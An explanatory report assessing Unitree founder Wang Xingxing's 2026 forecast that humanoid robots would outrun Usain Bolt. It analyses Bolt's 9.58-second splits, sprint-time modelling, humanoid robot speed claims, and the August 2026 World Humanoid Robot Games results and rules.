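# Wang Xingxing's forecast that humanoid robots would outrun Usain Bolt

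## What did Wang Xingxing say, and who is he?

On 17 March 2026 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree Robotics, said that by about the middle of the year humanoid robots might run 100 metres in under 10 seconds and overtake Usain Bolt. Bolt, a Jamaican sprinter, set the human world record of 9.58 seconds in 2009. In August 2026 a humanoid robot entered by a team called Tianjiao won the 100-metre final of the World Humanoid Robot Games, an annual robot sports competition in Beijing, in 8.64 seconds, according to Xinhua's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026).

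A humanoid robot has two legs and a roughly human layout, though some human parts may be missing. Unitree took the head and hands off its H1 humanoid, a 62-kilogram machine with legs 0.8 metres long, for a speed run in April 2026, as Wang Songsong (2026) reported in *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second*. Some sprinting robots run without arms.

### Wang and his company

Wang comes from Ningbo, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, and was in his mid-thirties when he made the forecast. He built his first small two-legged robot as a first-year engineering student at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, using about 200 yuan (US$30) worth of parts. For his master's degree at Shanghai University, he spent around 20,000 yuan building XDog, a prototype robot dog. It went viral and attracted buyers and investors. By then Wang had taken a job at the drone maker DJI. He left after two months and registered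 Unitree in Hangzhou in August 2016, with a 50-square-metre office.

Unitree at first made only robot dogs, and for about three years it sometimes struggled to meet its payroll. Wang's idol was Marc Raibert of Boston Dynamics, an American firm known for its agile walking robots, but Wang had a different business in mind. In a 2021 interview he said that Boston Dynamics made more capable robots and released them slowly, while Unitree wanted to sell to individuals at much lower prices. Unitree later moved into humanoids, and in August 2024 it released the G1, which is about 1.27 metres tall, for mass production at around US$16,000.

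That approach made Unitree the world's largest maker of humanoids. It shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, more than any other company, and had revenue of nearly 1.7 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). It aimed to ship 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree founder says humanoid robots will run faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Wang had also become a public figure. In early 2025 he was the youngest person in the front row at a symposium that President Xi Jinping held for the heads of leading Chinese companies.

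Unitree listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange on 19 August 2026, a week before the 100-metre final in Beijing. The exchange had accepted its application in March, according to The Standard's *Unitree H1 sets 10ms global speed record*, so Unitree was already planning a share sale when Wang made his forecast that month.

### The speech at Yabuli

The Yabuli China Entrepreneurs Forum is an annual meeting of Chinese business leaders in Yabuli, a ski resort in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. In February 2026, a few weeks before the forum, Wang said that robotics technology was then at the level of a 10-year-old child, as TechNode (2026) reported.

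At Yabuli, Wang acknowledged that robots still lost to people in sprint races. But he forecast that "by around mid-year" humanoid robots "may run faster than humans", especially in China but also in the rest of the world, and that their times for 100 metres "could drop below 10 seconds" (Cheng, 2026, *Chinese robotics founder says humanoids could outrun humans within months*).

As evidence, Wang said Unitree's humanoid could run 1,500 metres in just over six minutes, faster than anyone on the company's staff, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chilling to Think They're Catching Up*. That is about 4 metres per second, well under half the speed needed to run 100 metres in 10 seconds. Wang also said that what he called the "Kung Fu Model", which Unitree had introduced the year before, had greatly improved how its robots moved and reacted. In theory, he said, an ordinary person would already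 find it hard to outdo a robot about 1.8 metres tall.

The forecast looks bold next to the best race result of the time. Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, had run 100 metres in 21.50 seconds at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, an average of about 4.65 metres per second. A robot would have to more than double that speed to finish in under 10 seconds. But in February 2026, Zhejiang University and the Shanghai company MirrorMe announced a full-size humanoid with a top speed of 10 metres per second, named after the sprinter (and called MirrorMe Bolt in this report to avoid confusion). Anyone who had seen that figure had reason to think the race times were out of date.

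Wang Xingxing was also not the first to make this prediction. In October 2025, Peng interviewed Wang Chuang, an executive at the rival humanoid maker AgiBot, for *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says* (2025), which is also the source of the 21.50-second result. Wang Chuang expected robots to beat Bolt at the 2026 Games, because he said robots can improve very quickly when their makers tune them for a single job such as running. He picked the right event five months before Wang Xingxing spoke, but it was Wang Xingxing's version that caught on. The day after the speech, Ning (2026) reported in *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’* that it had set off a public discussion about what use such a fast robot would be.

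### What the headlines ran together

Wang spoke in Chinese, and the English reports of his words differ on points that affect whether the forecast came true.

| Report | How certain | What robots would beat | By when | Whose robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng | "may", "could" | Humans; 10 seconds | Around mid-year | Worldwide, especially China |
| Wang Songsong | Will | Bolt, by "a bit" | Middle of the year | China and worldwide |
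| TechNode | Will; "potentially" for the time | Human limits; 10 seconds; 9.58 seconds | Mid-year | Worldwide, especially China |
| CnTechPost | Will | 10 seconds; 9.58 seconds | "This year" and mid-year | Worldwide, particularly China |
| Ning | Could | Bolt | This year | Robots in general |
| Asia Business Daily | Will | 10 seconds, and "ultimately" 9.58 | A few months for the 10 seconds | "Our robots" |

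Running 100 metres in under 10 seconds requires an average speed above 10 metres per second, while matching Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds requires about 10.44. A robot that ran 9.8 seconds would meet the first mark but finish more than two metres behind Bolt. Cheng conflated the two marks by writing that times below 10 seconds would put robots ahead of Bolt's record. In the quotation in Asia Business Daily, Wang expects robots to reach 10 seconds in a few months and to break Bolt's record at some later point. If that version is right, he never promised a win over Bolt by the summer. But most of the other reports give mid-year as the date for beating Bolt, and Wang Songsong has him saying outright that robots would be a bit faster than Bolt by then. On balance, it seems fair to hold Wang Xingxing to both marks.

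The choice of deadline matters more. "By around mid-year" points to the end of June or a little after, while "this year" leaves until 31 December. CnTechPost put the later deadline in its headline and the earlier one directly underneath. The winning time came in August, after the mid-year deadline but within the year, so a reader who saw only "this year" would score the forecast as a plain success. Wang's date was the middle of the year. Four of the six reports give it, and a fifth has "within a few months", which in March meant much the same thing.

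He was also talking about the whole industry. Only Asia Business Daily quotes him as saying "our robots", and it drew on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, which was citing Chinese and Korean media. "Our" may have meant China's robots, or it may have been added in translation. The other reports that specify whose robots he meant agree on humanoids worldwide, with China in the lead. A robot from one of Unitree's rivals could therefore prove Wang right about the speed, and Tiangong Ultra did so in the August heats with a run of 9.39 seconds, according to Xinhua.

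How firmly he put it is less certain. The "may" and "could" appear in Cheng's direct quotations, published the day after the speech, and Ning and TechNode kept some of the doubt. The flat "will" comes from paraphrases and the much-translated Korean version, so it is weaker evidence. Still, a reporter can add a hedge in translation as easily as drop one. The safest reading is that Wang thought the forecast likely enough to give it a date, but hedged it.

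In April, Unitree released a video of its H1 reaching a peak speed of 10 metres per second. The Standard wrongly wrote that this vindicated Wang's prediction. Even a robot that held that speed from the first step would need 10 seconds for 100 metres, and a real one has to start from a standstill. CnTechPost had made a related mistake in March when it gave Bolt's top speed as 10.44 metres per second, which is his average over the whole race. His peak was about 12.4.

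### The caution in the same speech

Wang was much less hopeful about the software, and told the forum that robots' artificial intelligence was lagging behind their bodies. According to Cheng, the most serious bottleneck was generalisation. Wang thought a "ChatGPT moment" for robots was at least two to three years away.

He was describing the field of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. While a chatbot takes in and produces text, a robot's software takes in camera images and joint positions, and must send motor commands quickly enough to keep the robot upright and its hands working on the task.

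Generalisation means performing well on tasks, objects or places that were not in the training data. Wang discussed the problem in a speech at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, covered by Wu (2026) in *机器人产业最快两三年迎来爆发临界点*. He said that with enough data and practice in one fixed setting, many of today's models succeed at a task nearly 100 per cent of the time, but the success rate drops sharply if someone changes the object or the surroundings. A robot that has practised lifting one kind of bottle off one shelf may fumble with a different bottle, or with the same bottle in another room. A straight running lane hardly changes between races, so Wang could be optimistic about the sprint without contradicting his caution about housework.

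At Yabuli, Wang also said that Unitree planned to have several thousand humanoids, and perhaps as many as 10,000, working in real surroundings by the end of 2026, Asia Business Daily reported. They would work more than 10 hours a day to collect training data.

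## What does it take to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds?

Usain Bolt ran his 9.58 seconds in the final of the World Championships in Berlin on 16 August 2009, taking 0.11 seconds off the record he had set at the Beijing Olympics a year earlier. *Biomechanical analysis of the sprint and hurdles events* (Graubner and Nixdorf, 2011) explains how German sport scientists timed each part of the race with video cameras in the stands and tracked the runners' speed with lasers. Their measurements show where Bolt gained and lost time, and so what a robot has to do to match him.

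### Bolt's run, section by section

Bolt reacted to the gun in 0.146 seconds. The German Athletics Federation's *Biomechanical analyses of selected events at the 12th IAAF World Championships* gives his time for each 20-metre section. The speeds below are the length of each section divided by his time for it.

| Section | Time for the section (s) | Clock at the end (s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
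| 0–20 m | 2.88, including the reaction | 2.88 | 6.94 |
| 20–40 m | 1.76 | 4.64 | 11.36 |
| 40–60 m | 1.67 | 6.31 | 11.98 |
| 60–80 m | 1.61 | 7.92 | 12.42 |
| 80–100 m | 1.66 | 9.58 | 12.05 |

The first 20 metres took 30 per cent of Bolt's time, because the clock ran while he reacted and he then had to accelerate from a standstill. He already led the field by then, as World Athletics' *Bolt’s 100m World record analysed every 20 metres* (2009) reported the next day, but only by 0.02 seconds. Tyson Gay of the United States, who came second in 9.71 seconds, lost ground to him in every 20-metre section: 0.04 seconds in the first, 0.02 in each of the next three and 0.03 in the last.

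Bolt was about 3 per cent slower over the last 20 metres than over the 20 before. Gay and Asafa Powell, who came third, slowed by slightly more. Even world-class sprinters tire at this stage, Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana, said in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). *The force, power and energy of the 100 meter sprint* (Helene and Yamashita, 2009) gives Bolt's 10-metre splits. His fastest was 0.81 seconds, from 60 to 70 metres, and each of his last two was 0.83 seconds.

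The video splits suggest that Bolt slowed slightly after reaching top speed, and they seem more reliable than a laser analysis that found almost no slowing. In *Multicomponent Velocity Measurement for Linear Sprinting*, Štuhec, Planjšek and colleagues (2023) processed the laser data with new software and concluded that he held his top speed almost unchanged from 50 metres to the finish. But their figures for the final 10 metres conflict. They list an average speed of 11.84 metres per second and a time of 0.81 seconds, which would mean an average of about 12.3.

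### Why sources disagree about his peak

Published figures for Bolt's peak speed in Berlin range from 12.2 metres per second (Gizmodo, *It's Official*) to 12.42 (TechSpot, 2026). The higher figure matches his average between 60 and 80 metres, so it is an average rather than an instantaneous speed. The lasers measured his speed from moment to moment. Helene and Yamashita quote a maximum of 12.27 at 65 metres, while Štuhec and colleagues found 12.32 at about 52.5 metres. *How fast can a human run?* (2012), a study of the limits of sprinting, gives 12.34.

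An average over 20 metres cannot be higher than the runner's top speed within them, so 12.42 and 12.27 metres per second cannot both be right. A timing difference of 0.02 seconds is enough to explain the gap. Bolt passed 60 metres at 6.31 seconds according to the German federation, but at 6.29 according to the splits in Helene and Yamashita. Both sources give 7.92 seconds at 80 metres. Using 6.29 instead of 6.31 lengthens the section from 1.61 to 1.63 seconds and lowers the average from 12.42 to 12.27. Helene and Yamashita put the uncertainty in the splits at about 0.02 seconds, as large as the disagreement between the two sources.

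Hernández Gómez, Marquina and Gómez (2013), in *On the performance of Usain Bolt in the 100 metre sprint*, fitted a mathematical model to the measurements and also got 12.2 metres per second, as the speed that Bolt was approaching. The model gives a smooth curve, and smoothing of this kind tends to understate a peak.

Sources differ even more on where Bolt reached his top speed, because his speed changed so little in the second half of the race that a small error can shift the peak by 10 metres or more. These differences don't matter much for comparisons with robots, since running 100 metres at a constant 12.42 metres per second instead of 12.2 saves only about 0.15 seconds.

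### Average speed and peak speed

Confusing the peak with the average is a much bigger mistake. Bolt's average of 10.44 metres per second is far below his peak because it includes the slow first part of the race. His other races have the same gap. *Kinematics of Usain Bolt's maximal sprint velocity* (Čoh, Hébert-Losier, Štuhec and colleagues, 2018) reports that when he won in Zagreb in 9.85 seconds in 2011, he averaged 10.15 metres per second but covered his fastest 20 metres at 12.14.

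CnTechPost's *Unitree robot hits 10 m/s to break world record* (2026) repeated the outlet's earlier mistake of treating 10.44 metres per second as Bolt's peak speed, and so described the H1 as only marginally slower than him after its April run. China Daily (2026) also converted Bolt's record to 10.44 metres per second in its report on the H1, without explaining that this was an average. The H1's peak speed is about 4 per cent below Bolt's average but nearly 20 per cent below his peak.

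A peak speed is also easier to achieve than a race time, because the robot has to hold it only for a moment. Unitree did not publish a complete 100-metre time for the April run, and it acknowledged that its measuring equipment could be inaccurate, TechSpot reported.

### From top speed to race time

A simple formula gives a rough race time from a top speed. It describes how a sprinter's speed builds up, and it goes back to work by Furusawa, Hill and Parkinson in 1927, according to *Radar Sensor Data Fitting for Accurate Linear Sprint Modelling*:

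v(t) = V(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here v(t) is the runner's speed t seconds after starting to move, V is the top speed, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The Greek letter τ (tau) is the number of seconds the runner takes to reach 63.2 per cent of top speed, as *Effects of the Flying Start on Estimated Short Sprint Profiles* explains, so a larger τ means the runner gets up to speed more slowly. After three times as long, the runner has reached about 95 per cent. Dividing V by τ gives the acceleration at the very start.

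Adding up the speed over time gives the distance x(t) that the runner has covered:

x(t) = Vt − Vτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

By the end of a 100-metre race, e^(−t/τ) is usually close to zero, which leaves x ≈ V(t − τ). The runner has got as far as someone who ran at top speed all the way but set off τ seconds late. Setting the distance to 100 metres, and adding the starting delay d between the gun and the first movement, gives the total time T:

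T ≈ d + 100/V + τ

Bolt's run is a good test of the formula. Helene and Yamashita fitted a slightly more elaborate version to it, and their results correspond to a V of 12.43 metres per second and a τ of about 1.28 seconds. This V is a parameter of the fitted curve and is a little higher than any speed the lasers recorded. With these values and Bolt's reaction time of 0.146 seconds, the simple formula gives 9.47 seconds, which is 0.11 seconds too fast because it leaves out his gradual loss of speed.

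A runner who held 12.43 metres per second from start to finish would need 8.05 seconds. Bolt took about 1.5 seconds longer, and he lost nearly all of that time at the start. To lose so little, he had to accelerate at first by about 9.7 metres per second every second, almost as quickly as a falling object. Hernández Gómez and colleagues calculated that his power output peaked at about 2,600 watts, or 3.5 horsepower, less than a second into the run, when he was moving at half his top speed.

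The same arithmetic works for robots. The last column below gives each one Bolt's reaction time and his τ.

| Top speed V (m/s) | 100/V (s) | Time left for the start to tie Bolt (s) | Race time with Bolt's start (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | None | 11.42 |
| 12.66 | 7.90 | 1.68 | 9.32 |
| 14.5 | 6.90 | 2.68 | 8.32 |

A robot with a top speed of 10 metres per second cannot run 100 metres in under 10 seconds, however well it starts. Even with Bolt's start, it would have more than 18 metres left to run when he crossed the line.

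The second row uses the peak speed that Unitree claimed in August 2026 for a prototype it calls Superman. This is higher than any of the figures for Bolt, but to tie him the robot could lose only 1.68 seconds at the start, and Bolt lost about 1.5. If the robot reacted as quickly as he did, it would initially have to accelerate at just over 8 metres per second every second. So a robot only slightly faster than Bolt at full speed also has to start nearly as well as he does.

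At 14.5 metres per second the start matters much less. The robot could stand still for a second after the gun, as Tiangong Ultra nearly did in its first run under Bolt's time, and still match 9.58 seconds if it lost no more than 1.68 seconds getting up to speed. Human sprinters probably cannot run fast enough to make up for such a slow start. *How fast can a human run?* estimates that people could reach at most about 12.75 metres per second, which would bring the 100-metre record down to around 9.27 seconds.

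These are estimates. V has to be a speed that the robot can hold to the finish, so using a brief peak speed from a company's video will make the result too optimistic. The formula is also less exact for a robot that takes a long time to reach full speed. With a V of 14.5 metres per second and a τ of 2.5 seconds, it overstates the time by about 0.06 seconds.

### What a human record requires

World Athletics, which governs the sport, accepts a 100-metre time as a world record only if the tailwind averaged no more than 2.0 metres per second. Gay ran 9.68 seconds at the 2008 US Olympic trials, when Bolt's record was 9.72, but the time did not count as a record because the tailwind was 4.1 metres per second, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on Bolt on the Chinese site Douban.

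Bolt had a legal tailwind of 0.9 metres per second in Berlin. Helene and Yamashita write that researchers generally find each metre per second of tailwind takes about 0.05 seconds off a sprinter's time, so in still air he might have run about 9.63. Hernández Gómez and colleagues estimated 9.68, using a method they call crude. Helene and Yamashita's own model added 0.16 seconds, but they acknowledged that this was more than other research supports. The robots at the 2026 Games in Beijing had no tailwind because they raced in an indoor speed-skating arena, so a strict comparison would add a few hundredths of a second to Bolt's time.

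The timing has to be automatic. The clock starts with the gun and stops when the runner's torso reaches the finish line, so a slow reaction adds to the runner's time. A robot's time is comparable only if the clock also starts at the signal and not at the robot's first step.

Human sprinters must start from a crouch in starting blocks, which give them something to push back against so they gain speed quickly. They must also keep still until the gun. Officials treat a reaction faster than 0.1 seconds as a false start because they assume nobody can hear the gun and respond that quickly. A robot that received the signal electronically could in principle start up to 0.1 seconds sooner than the rules allow a person to.

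Officials also have to ratify a record afterwards, and World Athletics still listed Bolt's as pending on the day after the race. The rules do not require a sprinter to stop safely, so one who fell just after the finish would keep the record. Guinness World Records does require a safe stop from robots in its category for the fastest 100 metres on two legs. Crowley, Dao and colleagues set that record with a robot called Cassie. Their 2025 paper, *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, explains that the machine must begin at a standstill behind the line, run the distance and return to a standstill, all without falling.

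## Did a humanoid robot beat Bolt's time?

A humanoid robot beat Bolt's time on 22 August 2026, when Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds in a heat of the World Humanoid Robot Games. Four days later, a robot of the same model won the final in 8.64 seconds. Wang Xingxing was therefore right about the speed but wrong about the date, because no humanoid appears to have run a timed 100 metres in under 10 seconds by the middle of the year.

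### Four years of speed records

After a humanoid beat Bolt's time, Hola recalled that Cassie, the two-legged robot with the Guinness record for 100 metres, took 24.73 seconds in 2022. Cassie is essentially a pair of legs and so isn't a humanoid in the usual sense. Most of the speeds reported between 2022 and the 2026 Games came from the makers' own tests, and several were peaks that the robot may have held only briefly.

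| Date | Robot | Speed (m/s) | Peak or average | Type of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cassie | 4.04 | Average over 100 m | Timed record attempt |
| August 2025 or earlier | Unitree H1, standard model | 3.3 | Unclear | Speed record, details unclear |
| August 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | 4.65 | Average over 100 m | Race |
| February 2026 | MirrorMe Bolt | 10 | Peak | Developers' treadmill test |
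| 11 April 2026 | Unitree H1, modified | 10 to 10.1 | Peak | Company test |
| 19 April 2026 | Honor's Lightning | 6.97 | Average over 21.1 km | Race |
| 17 August 2026 | Unitree's "Superman" | 12.66 | Peak | Company video |

It is unclear when the H1 reached 3.3 metres per second, but it was probably before August 2025. *China’s Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality* (Hu, 2026) calls that speed a record set by the standard H1 that month, but it can't have been a record by then. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, also in August 2025, Tiangong Ultra averaged 4.65 metres per second over 100 metres. Even the winner of the 1,500 metres averaged 3.8, based on the time of 6 minutes 34.40 seconds in the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

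Those first Games included the first 100-metre sprint for humanoids, according to Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025). Unitree won four gold medals in the running events, but Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. Peng reported that people steered the robots forward, backward, left or right by remote control, while software handled the movement of the body.

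Six months later the published speeds had more than doubled. MirrorMe Bolt is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms, and its developers called it the world's fastest full-size running robot, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). It reached 10 metres per second on a treadmill in a race against MirrorMe's founder, Wang Hongtao, as Ngo reported in *Chinese humanoid robot sets 10 m/s speed record, nearing elite sprinters* (2026). Wang Hongtao eventually faltered and the robot kept going. But a treadmill runner doesn't have to push through still air, and the test didn't show how quickly the robot could start.

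Unitree ran its modified H1 on an ordinary athletics track in April, four weeks after Wang Xingxing's speech. CGTN's *Humanoid robot reaches 10 m/s in test, company says* (2026) reports that Unitree described the result as a new speed record for humanoids. heise online's *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint* gives the peak as 10.1 metres per second, which would put the H1 only 1 per cent ahead of MirrorMe Bolt. The record is doubtful because the margin is so small and Unitree itself had warned of possible measurement error.

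### The half marathon

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid beat a human running record in a public race, but over a much longer distance, the half marathon. Lightning, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, won Beijing's half marathon for humanoids in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon the month before, was 57 minutes 20 seconds. A year earlier the winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, according to Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026).

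Another Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, finished before Lightning, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 and left those of autonomous robots unchanged, according to qisuen.cn's *2026亦庄半马,中国人形机器人,跑赢了全人类!*. This gave the faster robot an adjusted time of about 57 minutes 59 seconds. Autonomous Lightning robots took the first three places.

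The race was better evidence than the company videos because it had a public start and finish and the robot had to keep going for 50 minutes. But Lightning averaged 6.97 metres per second, which is still slower than a sprint. At that speed, 100 metres takes 14.3 seconds.

### Superman

Unitree announced its Superman prototype on 17 August, five days before the second Games, and claimed a maximum speed of 12.66 metres per second, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump*. Unitree said it had spent just over three months on the robot and still had many improvements to make. The figure was again a top speed from the company's own video, not a 100-metre time.

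### Five days in August

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place at the National Speed Skating Oval in Beijing. The main 100-metre results are below, along with a trial that Honor ran separately.

| Date | Robot or team | Run | Time (s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 22 August | Honor's Lightning | Trial, not a race | 9.32 | 10.73 |
| 22 August | Tiangong Ultra | Heat | 9.39 | 10.65 |
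| 22 August | Honor's Lightning | Same heat | 9.47 | 10.56 |
| 22 August | Unitree's own team | Same heat | 12.41 | 8.06 |
| 25 August | Honor's Lightning | Semi-final round | 8.94 | 11.19 |
| 25 August | Tiangong Ultra | Semi-final round | 8.86 | 11.29 |
| 26 August | Tiangong Ultra | Final, large class | 8.64 | 11.57 |
| 26 August | Tianxiao team | Final, small class | 11.98 | 8.35 |

Honor's 9.32 seconds is the least well supported of these times. Ibrahim and Chan (2026) make clear in *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* that it is the company's own figure. 央视新闻's *9秒32 机器人打破人类百米纪录* (2026), a clip from the state broadcaster CCTV, describes the run as an outdoor test, so wind may have helped or hindered the robot.

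Reports also disagree about when the trial happened. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) puts it two hours after the 9.39-second heat, while Ibrahim and Chan put it before the Games opened. The earlier time is more likely, because the heat took place during the opening ceremony that evening and CCTV's clip was already online at 20:41.

The time itself is plausible. Honor gave a peak speed of 14.5 metres per second, and a robot holding that speed for the whole distance would finish in 6.9 seconds. That leaves about 2.4 seconds for reacting and accelerating, compared with roughly 1.5 for Bolt.

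The heat was the first public race in which a humanoid beat 9.58 seconds, and two robots did so. Lightning led from the start, and Tiangong Ultra overtook it only near the finish, as 曹 (2026) reported from the arena in *机器人运动会百米跑进9秒39，打破博尔特纪录*. Flashscore's *Robot Olympics moves one step closer after 'humanoid' runs 100m in 9.39s* describes the race in the same way. Lightning finished 0.08 seconds behind Tiangong Ultra, in a time close to its own trial, which makes a timing fault harder to suspect than if only one robot had been fast.

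Both robots improved by about half a second in the semi-finals three days later, according to 快科技's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026). Tiangong Ultra then improved by another 0.22 seconds in the final. It had started slowly in the heat, so a better start alone could account for much of its 0.75-second improvement over five days.

The robot that won the final ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, well under Bolt's record. Judging by his splits in Berlin, Bolt would still have had about 11 metres to run at that point. Honor's team came third, and Reuters' *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026) includes a photograph of Tiangong Ultra robots finishing ahead of the Lightnings, so Tiangong Ultras apparently took the first two places.

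AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that the Tiangong Ultra model ran all three record times in competition (9.39, 8.86 and 8.64 seconds). More than one robot of that model was involved, since the Tianzhuo team entered the one that ran 9.39 and the Tianjiao team entered the winner of the final. Some early reports gave the winning time as 8.84 seconds because AP had published that figure by mistake. AP later corrected it, as the copy in The Journal notes.

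No faster timed run seems to have followed by early December 2026. In late October, Rojas (2026) was still presenting the August Games as news in *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds*, whose headline gives the semi-final time.

### How Unitree did

The robot from Wang's company, Unitree, finished last of the three in the record-breaking heat, in 12.41 seconds, and fell after crossing the line. Xinhua named five teams in the large-class final, and Unitree's own team was not among them.

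Unitree said in a statement on the evening of the heat that a shortage of time and staff, along with limited numbers and testing of its new robots, had forced it to drop several events it had entered. It said it had been concentrating on its mass-produced products, and apologised for not preparing properly. 上游新闻 carried the statement in *100米9秒39打破人类纪录！世界人形机器人运动会开幕，宇树预赛小组垫底*, a report from the Shanghai outlet The Paper.

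The result is hard to reconcile with the Superman video from five days earlier. A robot that held 12.66 metres per second would cover 100 metres in 7.9 seconds, so to finish in 12.41 it would have had to lose about 4.5 seconds at the start. The time fits a top speed of around 10 metres per second much better. Unitree may have raced an older or less finished machine, or Superman may have been unable to hold its top speed for long.

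Unitree's robots may still have been in the later rounds. The company said that some of its customers and partners were also competing, using Unitree machines they had developed further.

### What rules did the robots race under?

The 2026 Games divided the sprinters by height, with robots taller than 1.4 metres in the large class. 上游新闻 reported that this class had 40 teams in nine heats. The winner of the small-class final ran 11.98 seconds, faster than Unitree's time in the large class.

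A more important change was that the 100 metres was open only to fully autonomous robots in 2026, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to Run in Beijing in August!* (2026). A year earlier, people had steered robots down the track.

The most detailed source on the race rules is 2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), the organising committee's rulebook for the first Games. Some of its rules may have changed by 2026, but they show what sort of race this was:

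- The robot starts from a standing position behind the line, not from a crouch, and may leave only after the gun.
- The clock stops when the torso reaches the finish line, and the head, neck and limbs do not count. This matches the rule for people.
- A robot that lifts a foot between the call to take its mark and the gun gets a two-second penalty.
- A robot may stray out of its lane without a penalty, as long as it doesn't interfere with another robot. The organisers left an empty lane on each side of every runner.
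- If a robot falls, its team may ask the referee for permission to stand it up again, but the clock keeps running.
- An operator gives an autonomous robot the command to start, and after that the robot must finish the race on its own.

The last of these could make a robot's time slower. If the 2026 Games kept the rule, the clock ran while a person reacted to the gun and sent the command, and then while the robot responded. Bolt's time included only his own reaction, which took 0.146 seconds. So the robots did not necessarily benefit from electronic reactions, and a slow operator would have made their times worse.

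The rulebook also has a scoring rule that could have made the record time shorter than the robot's actual time. In 2025 the organisers multiplied an autonomous robot's running time by 0.8 to get its official result, but left a remote-controlled robot's time unchanged. If 8.64 seconds were an adjusted time, the robot would actually have taken 10.8 seconds, much slower than Bolt.

Lightning's heat time of 9.47 seconds is very unlikely to have been discounted. The discount made up for the difficulty of running without a human driver, which every robot in the 2026 100 metres had to do. Lightning had also run its trial in 9.32 seconds. If the heat time was discounted, the actual run took 11.84 seconds, about 2.5 seconds longer than the trial only hours or days before.

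The 2025 result is less certain. If Tiangong Ultra ran autonomously, its actual time may have been 26.9 seconds rather than 21.50, which would make the improvement in a year even larger than it looks. Peng's description of remote control, however, suggests that 21.50 was the actual time.

The same question affects the longer races of 2026. Tiangong Ultra won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, against a human record of 43.03, and a robot from the Tianzhuo team won the 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, against a human record of 3 minutes 26. If these are actual times, both robots averaged more than Bolt's 10.44 metres per second. But the Beijing government announced the autonomous-only rule just for the 100 metres, so the old discount may still have applied to the longer races. If it did, the actual times were about 2 minutes 57 seconds for the 1,500 metres, still well under the human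 record, and 47.7 seconds for the 400 metres, slower than the human record.

### Does the time count as a record?

The 9.39-second run is not an athletics world record, and World Athletics has no reason to treat it as one. Carveth points out in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* that no independent body ratified the time. The Games organiser and the robot's maker announced it. The World Humanoid Robot Sports Federation, which sanctions the competition, itself grew out of the first Games.

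Carveth compares this with the treatment of human runners. Kiplimo ran a half marathon in 56 minutes 42 seconds in Barcelona in 2025, but World Athletics refused to accept it as a record because the pace vehicle had sheltered him from the wind. His official record is therefore the slower time from Lisbon. Nobody checks the robots in this way, and Honor lengthened Lightning's legs between the half marathon and the Games.

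These are good reasons not to list the robot's time with Bolt's, but weaker reasons to doubt that the robot was faster. A stopwatch error of 0.2 seconds could account for the 9.39, which beat Bolt's time by only 0.19 seconds, but the 8.64 would require an error of almost a full second. Spectators and photographers from AP and Reuters also watched the final, and other robots had beaten 9.58 seconds in earlier rounds. Conditions gave the robots no obvious help, since they ran indoors without a tailwind or starting blocks.

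### How did the forecast turn out?

Wang had said that humanoids might run 100 metres in under 10 seconds and beat Bolt's time of 9.58 seconds, and they did both. Reports of his speech differed on which mark he expected them to reach by mid-year, but this didn't matter because the first known race time under 10 seconds was also under 9.58.

He was also right to expect the breakthrough especially in China. X-Humanoid and Honor, both Chinese, produced all the times under 10 seconds in the table. Wang had also spoken of progress in the rest of the world, but there is less evidence of that. Teams from 16 countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States, came to the Games, but no maker outside China seems to have published a comparable sprint time.

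The forecast failed on timing. If "mid-year" means 30 June, Tiangong Ultra's first run under 10 seconds came 53 days late. Wang had given the industry about 15 weeks from the day of his speech, and it took nearly 23.

A maker whose robot was fast enough by June could have published a time without entering a race. Unitree had filmed its H1 on a track in April, and Honor released a time from its own trial in August, so either could have done the same in June. The fastest sprint speed any maker published before the deadline seems to have been the H1's peak of about 10 metres per second. A robot with that top speed would need more than 11 seconds for 100 metres, even with Bolt's start. Unitree's faster prototype was probably still at an early stage in June, because the company had spent only a little over three months on it by mid-August.

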